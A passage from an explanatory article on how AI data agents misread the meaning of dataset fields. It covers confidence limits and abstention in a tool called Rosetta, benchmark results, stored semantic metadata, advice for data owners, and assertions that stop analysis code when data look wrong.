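| Strongest evidence for the meaning | Highest confidence allowed |
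|---|---|
| The model's reading of the profile | 0.50 |
| A known pattern | 0.60 |
| Valid check digits | 0.85 |
| Documentation that states the meaning | 0.90 |
| A person's approval | 1.00 |

Documentation ranks above check digits because check digits show only what kind of values a column holds. For example, they can show that a column contains card numbers, but not whether the cards belong to customers or employees.

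The limits look sensible but had little effect on Rosetta's results. Every description in the main tests stayed at the lowest level, and Helwig found that the ranking contributed little to the tool's later decisions about which questions to answer.

### What the values revealed

Helwig took eleven public databases with human-written documentation and replaced all the table and column names with meaningless ones. Each score below is the percentage of the important words in that documentation that also appeared in a method's output, counting only the columns the method described. The language model was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

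| Method | Columns described | Full name | Description | Meaning of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns without a language model | 100% | 1.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Language model alone | 94% | 22.3 | 24.4 | 20.5 |
| Rosetta | 42% | 47.5 | 33.0 | 29.2 |

These scores understate how well the descriptions capture meaning, because a correct description can use different words. Descriptions that a separate judge rated fully correct averaged only 55%.

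Rosetta's advantage came from which columns it described. It made about four false statements per 100 columns examined, compared with 7.5 for the model alone, because it left more columns blank. On the 283 columns that both described, Rosetta's descriptions were slightly worse.

A separate comparison shows how much the model normally relies on names. When the names were hidden, the scores of the model alone fell from 75.2 to 7.4 on full names and from 59.7 to 14.9 on descriptions. Its score for what the values mean fell much less, from 29.6 to 24.3.

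### Seven columns with misleading names

Helwig also tested columns whose names didn't match their values. The task was to flag the columns that contained personal data. Four columns had names like `credit_card_number` and `email_address` but held ordinary integers or free text. Three had names like `c7` and `field_3` but held valid card numbers, email addresses or bank account numbers.

Rosetta got all seven right, while the same language model without the tool got five. The model alone found the three hidden columns, but wrongly flagged the plain integers in `credit_card_number` and `ssn` (a US Social Security number) as personal data.

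This test is very small. A tool that is right 65% of the time would get all seven right about one time in 20. Rosetta also found only one of the three hidden columns at first, because two parts of the program used different labels for the same type of data. Helwig fixed this and tested the same columns again.

The test also used data that is unusually easy to recognise. Card and bank account numbers have check digits, but Helwig found valid check digits in only three of 39,157 columns in public tables. A true-or-false field like `bp.R` has no comparable feature.

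### Leaving a column blank

Rosetta withheld descriptions for 393 of the 680 columns, and most of those omissions were justified. When used alone, the model adequately described 11% of those columns and 48% of the columns that Rosetta did describe.

In a medical database without its code lists, Rosetta decoded 95.5% of 134 diagnosis codes and declined to decode any of the 44 drug codes. Declining was correct because the drug codes are arbitrary registration numbers. The model without Rosetta also declined, so this result can't be attributed to the tool.

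When Helwig replaced Gemini with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Rosetta described 82% of the columns instead of 42%. It tried to decode almost all the drug codes and got about nine in ten wrong.

Rosetta's instructions had told the model to decline when the evidence was weak, but nothing enforced this. Helwig then enforced the rule in code, blocking descriptions of columns without pattern evidence and any decoding of drug codes. After this change, Rosetta left all 44 drug codes undecoded with each of the three models tested. The rule also removed 99 to 295 column descriptions per model, some of them correct.

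### What −1, 0 and +1 can't tell you

Suppose a column holds these values from 200 trials:

| Value | Trials | If +1 means left | If +1 means right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 80 | right | left |
| 0 | 10 | no response | no response |
| +1 | 110 | left | right |

One laboratory's mouse chose left 110 times, and the laboratory recorded left as +1. Another laboratory's mouse made the opposite choice on every trial, and that laboratory recorded right as +1. The two columns are identical, so a tool given only the column returns the same answer for both, and any answer about which sign means left is wrong for one of them.

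In Helwig's tests, Rosetta with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made mistakes of this kind. It described football players' heights as body weights in kilograms and decoded a patient status that meant "Living" as "Deceased".

Other columns can help show what a column means, as the patch position and the reward do for the wheel data. *Synthesis Without Training* (Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, 2026) uses relations between columns to produce artificial copies of datasets. A program profiles the columns, a language model proposes rules that connect them, and the program tests each rule on the real rows, partly to discard rules that the model invented from suggestive column names.

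Whether a tool accepts a false rule can depend heavily on its threshold. Zhao and colleagues required a rule to hold on at least 100 rows. The false rule "`bp.R` is the side the mouse licked" holds on every correct trial, so it would pass easily in a long recording. Rosetta's 90% threshold would reject it for a mouse that gets 80% of trials right, but accept it for one that gets 95% right. It's safer to look at what the rows that break a rule have in common, which in this case is that they are all error trials.

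Even several columns together can't show which side is left and which is right. If someone swapped the two sides throughout the dataset, in the patch positions as well as the choices, every relation between the columns would stay the same. In the wheel data, the field names `contrastLeft` and `contrastRight` identify the sides. A tool that hides every name therefore loses information it needs and has to get it from documentation.

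### Storing a meaning with its evidence

Agents usually discard what they have worked out about a field's meaning when a task ends, so the next agent has to start again. Two proposals from November 2026 would store the meaning along with the reasons for believing it.

The first is by Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *The Value Semantics Layer*. Each entry describes a field's role, which operations make sense for it, the conditions that apply, the evidence and a confidence score. An entry for the wheel data might look like this:

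| Part | Entry for `trials.choice` |
|---|---|
| Role | the side the mouse chose |
| Operations | count, compare between trials |
| Conditions | +1 is left, −1 is right; leave out 0 |
| Evidence | matches the side of the patch on rewarded trials |
| Confidence | 0.95 |

A program can use such an entry to reject bad code. In one of Mahmud and Kandogan's examples, a user asks for accounts with a "sustained negative balance". A simple search for balances below zero would also return an account that was overdrawn for only a day. The stored entry requires the agent to group transactions by account and sort them by time.

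They tested the idea on 124 requests that an agent had previously misinterpreted:

| Information given to GPT-4o | Fully correct, of 124 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary column descriptions | 17 |
| The stored facts as prose | 20 |
| The stored facts as structured entries | 35 |
| Structured entries, with a program that applied and checked them | 51 |

The same facts helped more as structured entries than as prose, and more still when a program enforced them. But the researchers graded the answers themselves, ran each request once and used an old model. Some of the program's rules also matched the wording of the test requests, so 51 is probably too high for new requests.

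The improvement was also smallest on the requests most relevant to misread fields, the 21 where the difficulty was choosing the right field for a concept. Structured entries solved three of these, and enforcement didn't solve any more.

Koutras, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the second proposal, a "semantic atlas", in *Data Agents Need a Map*. The atlas stores what each column holds, what each dataset covers and how datasets fit together, again with evidence and confidence. They tested part of it with Claude Code and Sonnet 5.5 on 104 questions about a collection of 2,854 tables. The agent answered 53.2% of the questions correctly without the atlas, and its accuracy with the atlas was within one percentage point of that. With the atlas, it read 21 to 31% fewer tokens, depending on how it received the information about related tables.

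So the atlas made the work cheaper without reducing errors overall, though it did help with one silent error. A question required the agent to match support cases to customer accounts, but only 55% of the identifiers matched because some had a `#` in front. A simple match would drop the rest without warning. The atlas described the problem and gave an example, and all three runs that looked it up removed the `#`, compared with one of three runs without the atlas.

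It's still unclear whether a stored confidence score makes an agent more careful. Koutras and colleagues hadn't added the scores to their prototype, and Mahmud and Kandogan hadn't checked whether their scores matched how often the entries were right.

A stored description can also become another label that an agent believes without checking. Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write notes about a set of databases and then use the notes to answer new questions. Short notes aimed at accuracy raised its score by 19 percentage points. Much longer notes about the structure of the data reduced the time it spent exploring but slightly lowered its accuracy. Patel and colleagues suggest the agent may have relied on the notes too much. Notes can also go out of date when someone changes the data.

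### What data owners can do

The people who collected the data already know what the fields mean. Zhang and Branson end their analysis of the agents' mistakes with four recommendations for them:

| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Release working code that loads, processes and analyses the data | not tested separately, since all eight datasets came with code |
| Use clear names, or explain the fields where they are defined | not tested on these datasets, but supported by the renaming experiments |
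| Include the processed variables that most users will need | not tested |
| Publish expected statistics and targets for sanity checks | not tested |

The best evidence for releasing code comes from the immigration study, where both agents matched every published odds ratio once they had the original commands. But agents may not use the code they are given. Some copied `bp.R` even though they also had the laboratory's code.

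Processed variables would probably help most with that error. If the files had both a `lick_direction` field and an `instructed_side` field, an agent would have no reason to guess. Zhang and Branson could test this easily by making that one change and rerunning the same agents.

Totals can't reveal swapped labels, so a laboratory should also publish the expected value of a statistic that would change if someone misread a field. For the wheel data, this could be the share of high-contrast trials on which the choice matches the side of the patch.

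Explaining how similar fields differ would also help. *Data.Readme* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for whole tables. A language model recorded in advance how similar tables differed and which ones belonged together, because names alone can be ambiguous: one test collection had 17 tables named "Sales". Agents with these notes did better than every other method with the same step limit in 92 of 96 comparisons, by up to 40 percentage points. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues, 2026) found that agents retrieved usable datasets more precisely when publishers had described them in a standard format. Both studies mainly show that documentation helps agents find the right data. They don't test whether agents then read each field correctly, but the same kind of note could explain the difference between an experiment id and a session id.

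### Assertions that stop the program

An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if a condition is false. *Writing scientific code using agents*, a post from a laboratory at the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, explains why scientific code needs assertions. A web server should keep running when it receives bad input, but an analysis should stop as soon as the data differ from what the scientist expects. Coding agents tend to write code that keeps running by filling gaps with default values. The post recommends telling them not to do this, and adding assertions to the full pipeline to check facts from the paper that must be true of the finished data.

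For the lick data, two assertions could look like this:

```
n = len(sessions)
assert n == 44, f"expected 44 sessions, found {n}"

# first_lick comes from the lick times, miss marks error trials
agree = np.mean(lick_direction[miss] == first_lick[miss])
assert agree > 0.95, f"label matches the lick on only {agree:.0%} of errors"
```

The first would have stopped the Codex run that converted only 12 sessions, and the second would have stopped all four runs that copied `bp.R`. The 0.95 threshold allows for a few badly recorded licks. If the data contain no error trials, `agree` isn't a number and the program also stops, as a scientist would want.

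The post describes one laboratory's practice and doesn't measure how many errors assertions prevent. An assertion's usefulness also depends on whether its writer understands the data. An agent that believes +1 means right may assert only that the column contains −1, 0 and +1, which would be true even if the agent were wrong about +1. Data owners can avoid this by publishing a short file of assertions with the dataset, so that agents test their conversions against expectations from people who know what the fields mean.
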